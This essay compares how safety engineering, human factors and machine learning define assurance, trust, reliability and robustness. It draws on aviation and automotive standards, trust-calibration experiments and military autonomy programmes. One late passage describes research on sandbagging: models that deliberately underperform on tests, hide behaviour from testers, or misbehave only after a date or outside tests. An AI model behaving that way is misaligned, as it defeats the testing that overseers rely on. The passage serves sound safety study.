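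Standards writers have mostly responded by adding requirements for data and performance while leaving the system-level safety analysis in place. In the car industry, ISO 21448, which became a full international standard in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality. It deals with harm that occurs when a vehicle works as designed but meets a situation it can't handle, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle even though no part has failed. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They redesign the system to handle the known hazards, and use simulation and road tests to look for unknown ones. The standard incorporates much of Leveson's point.

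ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, describes properties of an AI system that a manufacturer can use to argue that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue before it has a full standard. ISO is also planning a series of full standards with the same scope, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. The series is at an early stage, and its first part will cover definitions and concepts.

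Neither document says exactly how to get from a hazard to a requirement for a model. In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method that addresses this step. Earlier researchers had divided the life of a model into data management, training, verification and deployment, as Mohseni and colleagues explain. AMLAS adds two stages before these, in which engineers define the model's role in the system and derive its safety requirements from the system's hazards.

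For the imagined drone, the hazard might be that someone fires on a bus because the classifier labelled it a truck. The engineers would first ask what else stands between the label and the shot, such as a person who checks the image. They would then set a limit on how often the classifier may call a bus a truck, at stated distances and in stated light. That limit would determine what the data must contain, such as buses at dusk, partly hidden by trees. The engineers would use separate test data to check whether the model kept to the limit, and test it again once it was running in the drone. Following AMLAS, they would organise the evidence into a safety case. AMLAS is free guidance with no legal force of its own, so a developer who follows it still has to persuade whoever approves the system.

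### Learning assurance

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), acknowledges that requirements passed down from the system may not fully describe how a learned component behaves. It addresses this with learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work that shows developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The finished component must also perform at a specified level, handle new data and tolerate disturbances. Learning assurance covers how a requirement becomes a dataset and then a model, whereas DO-178C covers how it becomes code.

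*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies a learning assurance framework to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data. The framework produced a more detailed description of the component's operating conditions than earlier descriptions for the same use. The added detail gives testers more to check but does not by itself make the system safer.

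Tate uses "assurance" to mean confidence in a system's trustworthiness, but EASA treats AI assurance as one of four themes that make up trustworthiness, alongside transparency, human oversight and ethics. A supplier could therefore complete EASA's assurance work and still fall short on trustworthiness, for example because pilots could not realistically take over from the system. The word "level" can also confuse readers, because EASA's AI levels, from 0 to 3, describe how much the machine does without a person, whereas DO-178C's levels describe how much harm a failure could do.

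None of this was final law by autumn 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025 and a new draft of its technical guidance, covering more kinds of AI, in June 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments on the proposed rules closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

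The industry's companion standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is in draft. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers cannot use it for anything above assurance level C, so they cannot use it to get approval for a learned component whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The two organisations were aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which came out that month, still lists the standard as under development.

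The limit at level C is a sensible way to treat a technology whose faults engineers do not yet understand well. SAE International and EUROCAE worded their slides less carefully when they presented the draft at a US Federal Aviation Administration meeting in August 2025, writing that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Leveson would object, since a component can meet every threshold in a system that is still dangerous. The statement is defensible only because the draft also requires a hazard assessment of the whole system, from which the thresholds come. Without that context, a reader could conclude that a good enough test score makes a model safe.

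### Two engineering cultures

The National Academies committee concluded that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures, and that the two communities hardly interact. According to the committee, machine-learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, and companies have deployed systems in public without ensuring they are safe. It also reported that safety engineers are sceptical of AI and that some of their standards forbid certain uses of it.

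Part of the difference is in what each field tries to improve. Machine-learning researchers usually try to lower a model's average error on a shared benchmark and like methods that work everywhere. Training for a low average tends to sacrifice rare cases to common ones. A safety engineer may care most about a rare case, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. The committee therefore recommends dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and setting a separate error target for each, with the strictest targets where a mistake would do the most harm.

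The two vocabularies are easy to mix up, and the National Academies study does so in its own illustration of the gap. It compares an image classifier that is 97.0 percent accurate on the ImageNet benchmark with a safety-critical system that "must have an error rate of 10⁻⁹". The study gives no unit for the error rate, but in the standards a figure that small is normally a rate per hour, whereas the accuracy is a share of images. The 97.0 percent comes from a 2019 paper by Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le, which counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. The model's first guess was right only about 84 percent of the time.

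The committee's conclusion still holds despite these problems. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a classifier that got 3 percent of them wrong would make over 1,000 mistakes an hour. Most might do no harm, but the rest of the system would have to catch nearly all of the dangerous ones. The committee suggests adding radar or laser sensors that still work when the camera does not, and having the model output an uncertainty estimate so that the vehicle can slow down when uncertainty is high. These estimates help only if they are calibrated, meaning that predictions given a 99 percent probability are right 99 percent of the time.

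These safeguards can also fail. A car allowed to drive itself only in clear weather must recognise fog, and if it relies on a learned component to do so, that component will sometimes be wrong. Engineers can test a detector for unfamiliar objects only on objects they have thought to include, and they cannot check before deployment whether those resemble what the car will meet. The committee also wants a separate team to collect its own test data, so that the people who trained the model do not choose the data used to test it. Safety engineers have long insisted on this kind of independence.

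## How human-factors researchers use trust

The risk calculation for the imaginary chemical plant assumed that, after an alarm, the operators would restore the cooling by hand nine times out of ten. Human-factors researchers study what such figures depend on. Operators who have heard false alarms all month may silence the next one without looking. Others, who have never known the alarm to miss a problem, may stop watching the temperature themselves and so overlook a problem when the alarm fails to sound.

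Human-factors researchers treat trust as a state of the person, which can be higher or lower than the machine warrants. It matters because it influences how much people rely on the machine. Lee and See's (2004) review *Trust in automation*, on which much later work builds, gives examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for about a day before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit. A more reliable controller might not have helped, because the operators weren't using the one they had.

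### Use, misuse and disuse

The field's standard terms come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse means neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a task without enough regard for the people involved and leave the operator with whatever the machine can't do. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

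In human-factors research, "misuse" does not imply bad intent. AI policy writers apply the term when someone uses a model for harmful purposes, such as writing malware, so two readers could interpret a promise of "low misuse risk" quite differently.

Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and observe that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a missile-warning device checks the sky 10,000 times and a missile is present only once. The device detects 99 percent of missiles and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the other checks. The crew can expect roughly 100 false alarms for each real one. A machine-learning engineer could correctly report that the device is 99 percent accurate, but the crew would still have good reason to doubt any particular alarm.

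### Lee and See's definition

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to take a risk on somebody, or as the state of being at risk. Lee and See prefer "attitude" because it leaves room for other influences on what people do. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes intention, and intention leads to action if circumstances allow. For example, a pilot may trust the autopilot and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. If trust meant using the autopilot, a researcher would have to record this pilot as distrustful.

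The beliefs come from three kinds of information, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. An operator of the imagined drone might have watched its classifier label 500 vehicles correctly (performance), know roughly how it tells a truck from a tank (process), and know that its designers built it for desert roads (purpose). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. For example, an operator who knows only the track record cannot predict how the classifier will perform over a forest.

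Lee and See use three further terms to describe how well a person's trust fits a machine. Calibration is the match between the person's trust and the machine's capabilities. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is poor if the machine gets much worse and trust drops only slightly. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the machine (functional specificity) or changes in the situation (temporal specificity).

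It's possible to get the average right and everything else wrong. Suppose the drone's classifier labels 95 percent of vehicles correctly in clear air but only 55 percent in haze, and 70 percent of its labels come in clear air. Overall it is right 83 percent of the time:

0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 55 = 83

An operator who has flown with it for months expects its labels to be right 83 times in 100, whatever the weather. Her unit tells operators to check the image themselves when they think a label is less than 75 percent likely to be right, so she never checks. Of every 1,000 labels, 170 are wrong, and 135 of those errors occur in haze. A colleague who adjusted his trust to the weather would check the 300 labels made in haze. If he checked them perfectly, 35 errors would remain. Checking 300 labels at random would leave about 119.

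If the unit raised its threshold to 90 percent, the first operator would check all 1,000 labels, including 700 that already met the standard. With the same level of trust, she would rely too much on the classifier in haze under the lower threshold and too little on it in clear air under the higher one. For safety, calibrated trust therefore has to match what the system can do in each situation, not just its average performance.

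### Measuring trust

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) credits the idea of calibrated trust to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir. Muir also ran some of the first experiments on trust in machines, which she published with Neville Moray in 1996. Volunteers ran a simulated milk-pasteurising plant, where they could leave a pump on automatic or control it by hand, and rated their trust in the automation as they went. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered them, even an error that didn't affect the plant's output. The more people trusted the automatic control, the more they used it and the less they watched it. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other functions, but not to separate equipment.

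Muir's ratings gave later researchers reason to think that a simple question could predict behaviour. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known questionnaire in 2000. It has 12 statements about "the system", some trusting and some suspicious, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. It is quick and lets researchers compare studies. But the statements normally refer to the system as a whole, so the drone operator who ignored the weather could give the same answers as her more careful colleague.

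Other researchers record what people do, such as how often they accept a machine's advice, override it or switch it off. This behaviour is usually what matters for safety, but it shows reliance, which has causes other than trust. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), in *Trust equals less death*, interviewed ten people in British defence and security. One described trust through the chain of command: "I trust something because I'm told to." Another pointed out that people can distrust a system while acknowledging that it is trustworthy. Pilots in the study tended to want to keep control, and less senior people in land forces tended to trust without question, although ten interviews are too few to establish a pattern.

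Researchers can record physiological signals, such as heart rate, sweating and gaze direction, continuously without interrupting the task, but these signals are the hardest to interpret. A pilot's heart may race because he distrusts the autopilot or because he is in a tight turn. An operator who stops looking at a display may trust it or just be busy.

The measures can disagree even when each works properly, because they measure different things. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), who gave people a questionnaire about their tendency to be complacent with automation, then had them monitor an automated system that sometimes failed. People with high complacency scores caught 53.4 percent of the failures, and those with low scores caught 18.7 percent. Using the questionnaire to screen out careless operators would have removed the group that caught more failures.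 Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but say this needs testing.

Razin and Alexander count more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. Choosing among them is harder because trust and capability are measured in different units. Researchers can't compare a trust score of 5 out of 7 with an accuracy of 83 percent unless someone decides how to convert one into the other. They can ask people to estimate the machine's accuracy instead, but in Lee and See's scheme an estimate is a belief, and trust is the attitude based on it. In practice, most experiments on calibrated trust test whether people rely on a machine when it is right and stop relying on it when it is wrong.

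### Reliance on language models

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind. In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded students on the fifth. The second experiment was the same, except that the students were not told the correct answers.

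With feedback, people followed an assistant with a perfect record 67 percent of the time and one that had always been wrong 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent of the time, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. People relied heavily on the assistant from the beginning, rather than starting out wary and learning to trust it, and cut back only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

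Even people who had received feedback could be misled if the assistant changed. In the first experiment, 24 students had an assistant that was right four times and then argued for a false answer. It persuaded them more often than chance would predict. Their trust matched the assistant's earlier accuracy, which was no longer a good guide to its behaviour.

The questions were deliberately hard to judge. In a trial run, people got 47 percent of them right, slightly worse than guessing. A trained radar operator would know much more about radar tracks than these students did about physics puzzles, and would probably catch more errors unaided. The result applies best to tasks where people can't easily check the answer, which are also the tasks they most want help with. Jones and colleagues also describe following the assistant's advice as "trusting" it. Lee and See would call that reliance, so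 even researchers in this field don't always distinguish the two.

Developers often hope that explanations will help people tell good answers from bad ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person saw eight answers from an AI model, four of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for each one they judged correctly. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation.

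| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The last column follows from the accuracy figures in the paper. Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides improve their judgement. The figures support this conclusion less well than Palod and colleagues suggest. Seeing the full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, and these people were as accurate overall as those who saw arguments on both sides. Each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgements,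 so a difference of five or six points could easily be due to chance.

The two columns are more useful than the ranking. A researcher who recorded only how often people accepted the AI's answers would find the same rate, 57 percent, in the group that saw nothing and the group that saw both sides, and would miss that the second group accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

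Lowering people's trust in every answer doesn't solve the problem either, because they will also reject more of the good ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people received AI advice on logic and estimation tasks. The experiment tested three remedies for overreliance, including a permanent disclaimer and highlighting the words the model was uncertain about. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test, but they generally failed to make reliance more appropriate.

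### The F-16's ground-collision system

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost their bearings, are concentrating on a target or have blacked out in a hard turn. Warnings can't help an unconscious pilot, and pilots learn to ignore warnings that come too often. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, takes over the controls instead. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency climb and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

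Its developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last, even though it is the system's purpose, because pilots can switch the system off and would do so if it kept interrupting low-level flying that they had under control. The developers called such interruptions nuisances and designed the system to act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

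Waiting that long reduces the margin for error, so the system may not prevent some crashes that an earlier intervention would have. Waiting can still be worthwhile. Suppose an early intervention would prevent 99 percent of crashes and a late one 95 percent, but the early version annoyed a fifth of pilots into switching it off. The early version would then prevent only about 79 percent of crashes across the fleet (0.99 × 0.8).

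In 2016 the system recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness, and the Air Force has since credited it with saving more than ten pilots. Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during its first year in service and found that most trusted it, partly because of the lives it had saved, while keeping a healthy scepticism. They also found that pilots might misuse the display cue that shows when an automatic recovery is approaching, for instance by treating it as a guide to how low they could fly.

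The developers identified what would make pilots reject the system and turned that into a limit on nuisance interventions, which engineers could test in flight. They did not have to write "pilots shall trust the system" into the requirements. Tate's objection that nobody can build trust into a system still holds, but the developers could remove a good reason for distrust.

### Air Combat Evolution

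In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched Air Combat Evolution to develop software that could fly a fighter in a dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle. A pilot who keeps checking what the aircraft is doing can't manage a battle, so the programme set out to measure and increase pilots' trust in the software.

The researchers did some of this work in a small jet trainer at the University of Iowa. The pilot whose trust they were measuring did other tasks while the aircraft manoeuvred, apparently under the software's control. A safety pilot in the other seat was actually carrying out the software's commands. Sensors recorded the first pilot's physical responses as clues to trust. These recordings can show trust changing from one manoeuvre to the next, which addresses some of the weaknesses of questionnaires. The signals are still ambiguous, because a hard turn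 affects the body whoever is flying.

Autonomous flying advanced quickly. In 2020 a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, and in 2023 software flew a modified F-16 against a crewed one. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes a flight in May 2024 in which the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the AI-controlled jet at more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued a crewed aircraft. Afterwards, Kendall said he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. A good dogfight is evidence that the software can manoeuvre, but very little evidence that it can identify what it is shooting at. Kendall's trust had low functional specificity, in Lee and See's terms, because it did not distinguish between these two functions.

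The Air Force has since moved on to a larger group of aircraft. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that pilots have begun flying F-16s modified so that AI agents can control them.

### Can a programme aim at more trust and at calibrated trust?

The two aims agree when people trust a system less than it deserves in every condition that matters, as may have been the case in the paper mills. The aims conflict when people trust the system too much in any of those conditions. If Air Combat Evolution had found that its software flew badly against unfamiliar tactics, pilots would have needed to trust it less, and the project would have had the same problem as the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme.

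Razin and Alexander advise defence testers not to maximise trust, and warn that vendors generally have an interest in doing so. If a poor system is transparent about its performance, people should trust it less, and testers should count that as a success. Using the format of the table from the experiment on explanations, a programme could set a goal that operators accept more of the system's right outputs and fewer of its wrong ones, with separate figures for each operating condition. That goal allows trust to rise where the system performs well. Unlike a target for average trust, it also requires someone to find out where the system fails.

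In 2026 the Air Force's discussion of AI agents has mostly been about how to increase trust. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. In *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, an Air & Space Forces Association (AFA) panel, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey describes the goal as "high trust human machine teams". People can trust a system or be comfortable with it for good or bad reasons, and neither "comfortable" nor "high trust" specifies which.

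Kendall, who has left office, told a meeting in July that operators need to build a basis for trust over time, through simulations and exercises with systems such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). The experiments by Jones and colleagues give a good reason to agree. In combat, an operator may never learn whether an agent identified a target correctly, but in a simulation the instructors know the right answer and can reveal it straight away. But the exercises have to include the conditions in which the agent fails, or operators will learn to trust it everywhere.

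*'Let the AI do it'* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Kendall argued at the same meeting that the military should let AI decide whom to kill once it is better than a person at doing so. This rightly makes trust conditional on performance. But "better" has the same weakness as the drone operator's 83 percent, because an agent could be better than people on average but much worse in a crowded city. A commander who knew only the average would use it there too.

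In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Cropsey also recommends a more cautious approach, starting with narrow tasks for which operators have a good sense of what the answer should look like, so that they can check the AI's work. Checking gives them some of the feedback that the students in the second experiment lacked.

That check takes time, which operators don't always have. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes anti-drone weapons, told a conference in September that airmen must be able to trust their systems when they have only seconds to respond to a mass attack. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Hiatt wants people in the loop at first, but eventually wants them to start the process and then stay out of it. An operator in that position can no longer adjust their reliance from one target to the next,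 so whoever decides to start the system has to know beforehand where it is likely to fail.

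## How machine learning uses reliable, robust and trustworthy

Most of what anyone can know in advance about where a learned component will fail comes from tests that machine-learning researchers design. These researchers prefer properties that they can score on a shared test, because nobody can tell which of two image classifiers is better if their laboratories test them on different photographs. When both use the same photographs, a third laboratory can see which is better, try fifty changes to it and keep those that raise its score. A sceptic can also rerun the test, whereas an outsider cannot rerun the Pentagon's judgement that confidence in a weapon is "sufficient". Many branches of the field have tracked their progress with shared tests.

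The drawback is that a score covers only what its test covers, and researchers use "reliable" and "robust" for several quite different scores.

### Test accuracy

To measure test accuracy, researchers hold back some labelled examples, train the model on the rest and count the share of the held-back examples that it gets right. They really want to know the model's true error, which Mohseni and colleagues write as a probability:

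R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], for pairs (x, y) drawn from D

Here *h* is the model, *x* is an input such as a photograph, *y* is its correct label, and *D* is the source of the photographs. Researchers can't calculate this figure because they don't have every photograph that *D* could supply, so they estimate it from the share of test images that the model labels incorrectly. If a classifier gets 98 percent of 1,000 test images right, its true accuracy is probably within about 0.9 percentage points of 98 percent.

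This is similar to an engineer's idea of reliability, since both are probabilities of correct performance under certain conditions. But an engineer writes the conditions down, for example "up to 40°C, in rain", whereas *D* is whatever process produced the images, and people may be unable to describe it. Test accuracy also doesn't specify a period of time. Mohseni and colleagues call a model with low test error "dependable", a word that dependability engineers use much more broadly, to include things like how easily people can repair a system.

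### Stated confidence

Most classifiers attach a probability to each label, such as "truck, 95 percent". Researchers check these probabilities by sorting the labels into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its labels that are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

The sum runs over the groups. Group *b* contains n_b of the *n* labels, acc_b is the share of the group's labels that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence.

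Suppose the drone's classifier labels 100 vehicles. It gives 60 labels a confidence of 95 percent, and 54 of those (90 percent) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 70 percent, and 30 of those (75 percent) are right.

ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.70| = 0.05

The classifier's confidence is therefore off by five percentage points on average, too high in one group and too low in the other.

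A calibration error of zero doesn't guarantee that a classifier's confidence is useful. The classifier in the earlier example was right 83 percent of the time overall, but much less often in haze. If it gave every label a confidence of 83 percent, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would be no more useful than the trust of the operator who ignored the weather. Mohseni and colleagues warn that the probabilities from deep neural networks do not fully represent uncertainty, so a mistake may come without warning.

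Users' trust in a model could be badly calibrated even if the model's confidence were perfectly calibrated, for instance if the display never showed them the confidence scores.

### Robustness to changed data and to attack

Researchers measure robustness to changed data by scoring a model on examples from a different source. *Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019) describes a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. It performed well on X-rays from the hospital where it was developed, but significantly worse on those from two other hospital networks. Each score was correct for its own source of X-rays, so calling the model "robust" would have meant little without naming the change in data.

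Adversarial robustness concerns changes that someone chooses in order to cause a mistake. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that people cannot see the difference, and the model may then give a wrong label with high confidence. To score resistance to this, researchers state exactly which changes they allow. One common rule lets the attacker change each pixel's brightness by at most ε, often 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The model is robust on an image *x* with correct label *y* if

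h(x′) = y for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change to the image. Researchers can't test every allowed change, so they calculate upper and lower bounds. Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 images correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 35 of those 95. It is robust on at most 60 images, and a stronger attack might lower that number. If a mathematical proof rules out any successful attack on 45 of the images, the true figure lies between 45 and 60.

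A real enemy can make changes larger than ε. A camouflage net over a tank changes thousands of pixels by much more than 8 steps, so these results would not apply to it. A contractor could report excellent robust accuracy in response to Directive 3000.09's robustness requirement without having tested the system against jamming or decoys.

Machine-learning researchers also disagree about terms. CSET says that a robust system stays within safe limits "even in unfamiliar settings", which would include the camouflage net. Saria and Subbaswamy find "robustness" too narrow and prefer "reliability", partly because a model can also fail when poor documentation leads people to use it for the wrong purpose. Mohseni and colleagues say that machine-learning papers often use "safety" loosely to mean resistance to attackers, which engineers would class as security.

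### Consistency over repeated tries

Saria and Subbaswamy borrowed their idea of reliability from engineering. They call a system reliable if, given a specification of the desired behaviour, it behaves consistently as intended and is not prone to error. Consistency has become more important with language models, which usually choose their words partly at random and so can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly another.

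Small error rates add up quickly over several steps. If processing an invoice takes eight steps, and a model has an independent 97 percent chance of getting each one right, the chance that it gets all eight right is 0.97⁸, or about 78 percent. It would get more than one invoice in five wrong.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google set out to measure this on easy tasks. They observe that models capable of gold-medal performance in the world finals of a programming contest can still fail at tasks people find simple. The exam has 544 questions, grouped in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

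The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. Small error rates compound, which could explain most of that fall, since four independent tries at 97 percent would all succeed only 89 percent of the time. Questions about images accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with these than with text.

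Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to people. The questions are therefore not a fair sample of easy tasks, and the 86 percent doesn't estimate how often a leading model would get ordinary office work right. It does show that a model can score 97 percent on single tries and still be quite inconsistent.

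Kelly and colleagues define reliability as whether a model consistently produces correct outputs. Their definition excludes service outages, which an engineer responsible for the whole system would also count as failures.

Safety engineers also care whether a model has a 3 percent chance of error on every question or always fails on 3 percent of questions and never on the rest, and repeated tries at each question can distinguish the two cases.

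| | Errors at random | Errors always on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 97% | 97% |
| Right on all of eight tries at one question | 78% | 97% |
| Right by majority vote of three tries | 99.7% | 97% |

The second model looks more reliable in a test of consistency, but its mistakes are harder to correct. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer removes nearly all the random errors but none of the errors that recur every time. Ariane 5's backup computer was no help for the same reason. Given eight different questions chosen at random, each model would answer all of them correctly about 78 percent of the time.

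Test designers also have to choose how often a model must succeed before they credit it with an ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets its time horizons at a 50 percent success rate. A model with a ten-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, so it cannot be relied on to complete any given ten-hour task unsupervised.

A 50 percent success threshold is reasonable for tracking progress, because testers can estimate the time horizon at that level from a modest number of tasks. To be 95 percent confident that a model succeeds at least 99 percent of the time, they would need about 300 tasks of similar difficulty with no failures. A defence programme that needed a 99 percent success rate could not work out whether a model achieves it from the 50 percent time horizon alone.

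### How AI safety researchers adopted "assurance"

AI safety researchers began with a different problem, which is that a model can score very well on the wrong thing. To study it, Leike, Martic and colleagues built small simulated worlds, described in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). A program moves around a grid and earns points, while a second score, hidden from the program, records how well it did what its designers wanted. In one world, the program earns points for reaching a goal, and only the hidden score penalises it for taking the quickest route, which pushes a box into a corner from which it can never be moved.

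Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind divided safety problems into two types. In a specification problem, the points the program sees don't match what the designers want. In a robustness problem, the points do match, but the program fails to earn them when conditions change or an adversary interferes.

In September 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added assurance as a third category in the first post on DeepMind's safety blog. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced the blog. CSET later adopted the same three categories for policy readers. It says that specification concerns whether a system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions, and that assurance is meant to establish that human operators can easily analyse and understand the system.

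Both words have changed meaning. To an engineer, a program that pushes the box into the corner may meet its specification, and validation should have caught the fault.

The change to "assurance" could cause more trouble. Tate's definition includes an authority, a stated use and a required level of confidence, and CSET's has none of these. If engineers understood a drone's classifier completely and refused to let anyone fly with it because of what they had learned, it would have high assurance in CSET's sense but none in Tate's. Still, understanding how a system works is some of the best evidence an authority can have, so research into how systems work contributes to assurance in both senses.

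"Trustworthy" is broader still, and no single score measures it. Researchers use it as a heading for properties they study separately, such as reliability, privacy and fairness, and official bodies define it with their own lists of properties. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a chapter on developing "trustworthy, secure and reliable systems" and an introductory section on building "a trusted ecosystem". A trusted ecosystem needs the public's trust, which people could withhold even from a trustworthy system.

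### What a model is trying to do

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses some of this vocabulary in its older engineering sense. Its *Our Research Agenda* (2025) describes safety cases as structured arguments that a system is safe in a specified environment, and some AI companies have taken up the idea. At an institute conference in November 2024, two specialists in critical systems presented Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), which draws on the engineering of systems such as aircraft flight controls.

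Much of the AI Security Institute's research, however, concerns how to prevent AI systems from attempting harm, a problem that does not arise with flight controls. Its researchers study this because they expect that people will be unable to reliably oversee or control sufficiently capable systems. Preventing such attempts is the main aim of alignment research, which tries to make a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend. The institute describes alignment as how "reliably" AI systems behave as intended, so judging reliability in this sense requires specifying whose intentions the system should follow.

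The institute's researchers are particularly concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse in a test than it could, or hides behaviour that testers are looking for. They plan to study models that misbehave only rarely, only after a certain date, or only when there are no signs of a test. If a model takes a harmful action once in 10,000 tries, a test of 1,000 tries would miss it about 90 percent of the time. If the model takes that action only after a certain date, no number of earlier tests will reveal it.

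A model that behaves differently when it is being tested would undermine the statistics of ordinary reliability testing, which assume that a component, such as a pump, behaves in the test as it will in service. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests because people had written software to make them do so. A learned model could develop this kind of behaviour in training without anyone intending it. This would be a problem for testing whether or not the model really has intentions.

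### Khlaaf's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, who works on the assurance of safety-critical systems, objects that AI researchers have given "safety" a new meaning. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that alignment with human values is a system requirement, which states what people want the system to do. Safety concerns the harm a system could do whether or not it meets its requirements. The computer in Leveson's chemical reactor example met its requirements, but the reactor still overheated. Developers who equate safety with alignment can skip the hazard analysis, and customers who see the familiar word "safety" may assume that someone has done it.

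Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call this "safety revisionism". They mainly object that AI developers have never had to meet a limit on risk agreed by society. They contrast this with nuclear power, for which Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should calculate the risk and let others decide how much to accept. Alignment scores are not tied to any such limit, so even an excellent score doesn't establish whether a system is safe enough.

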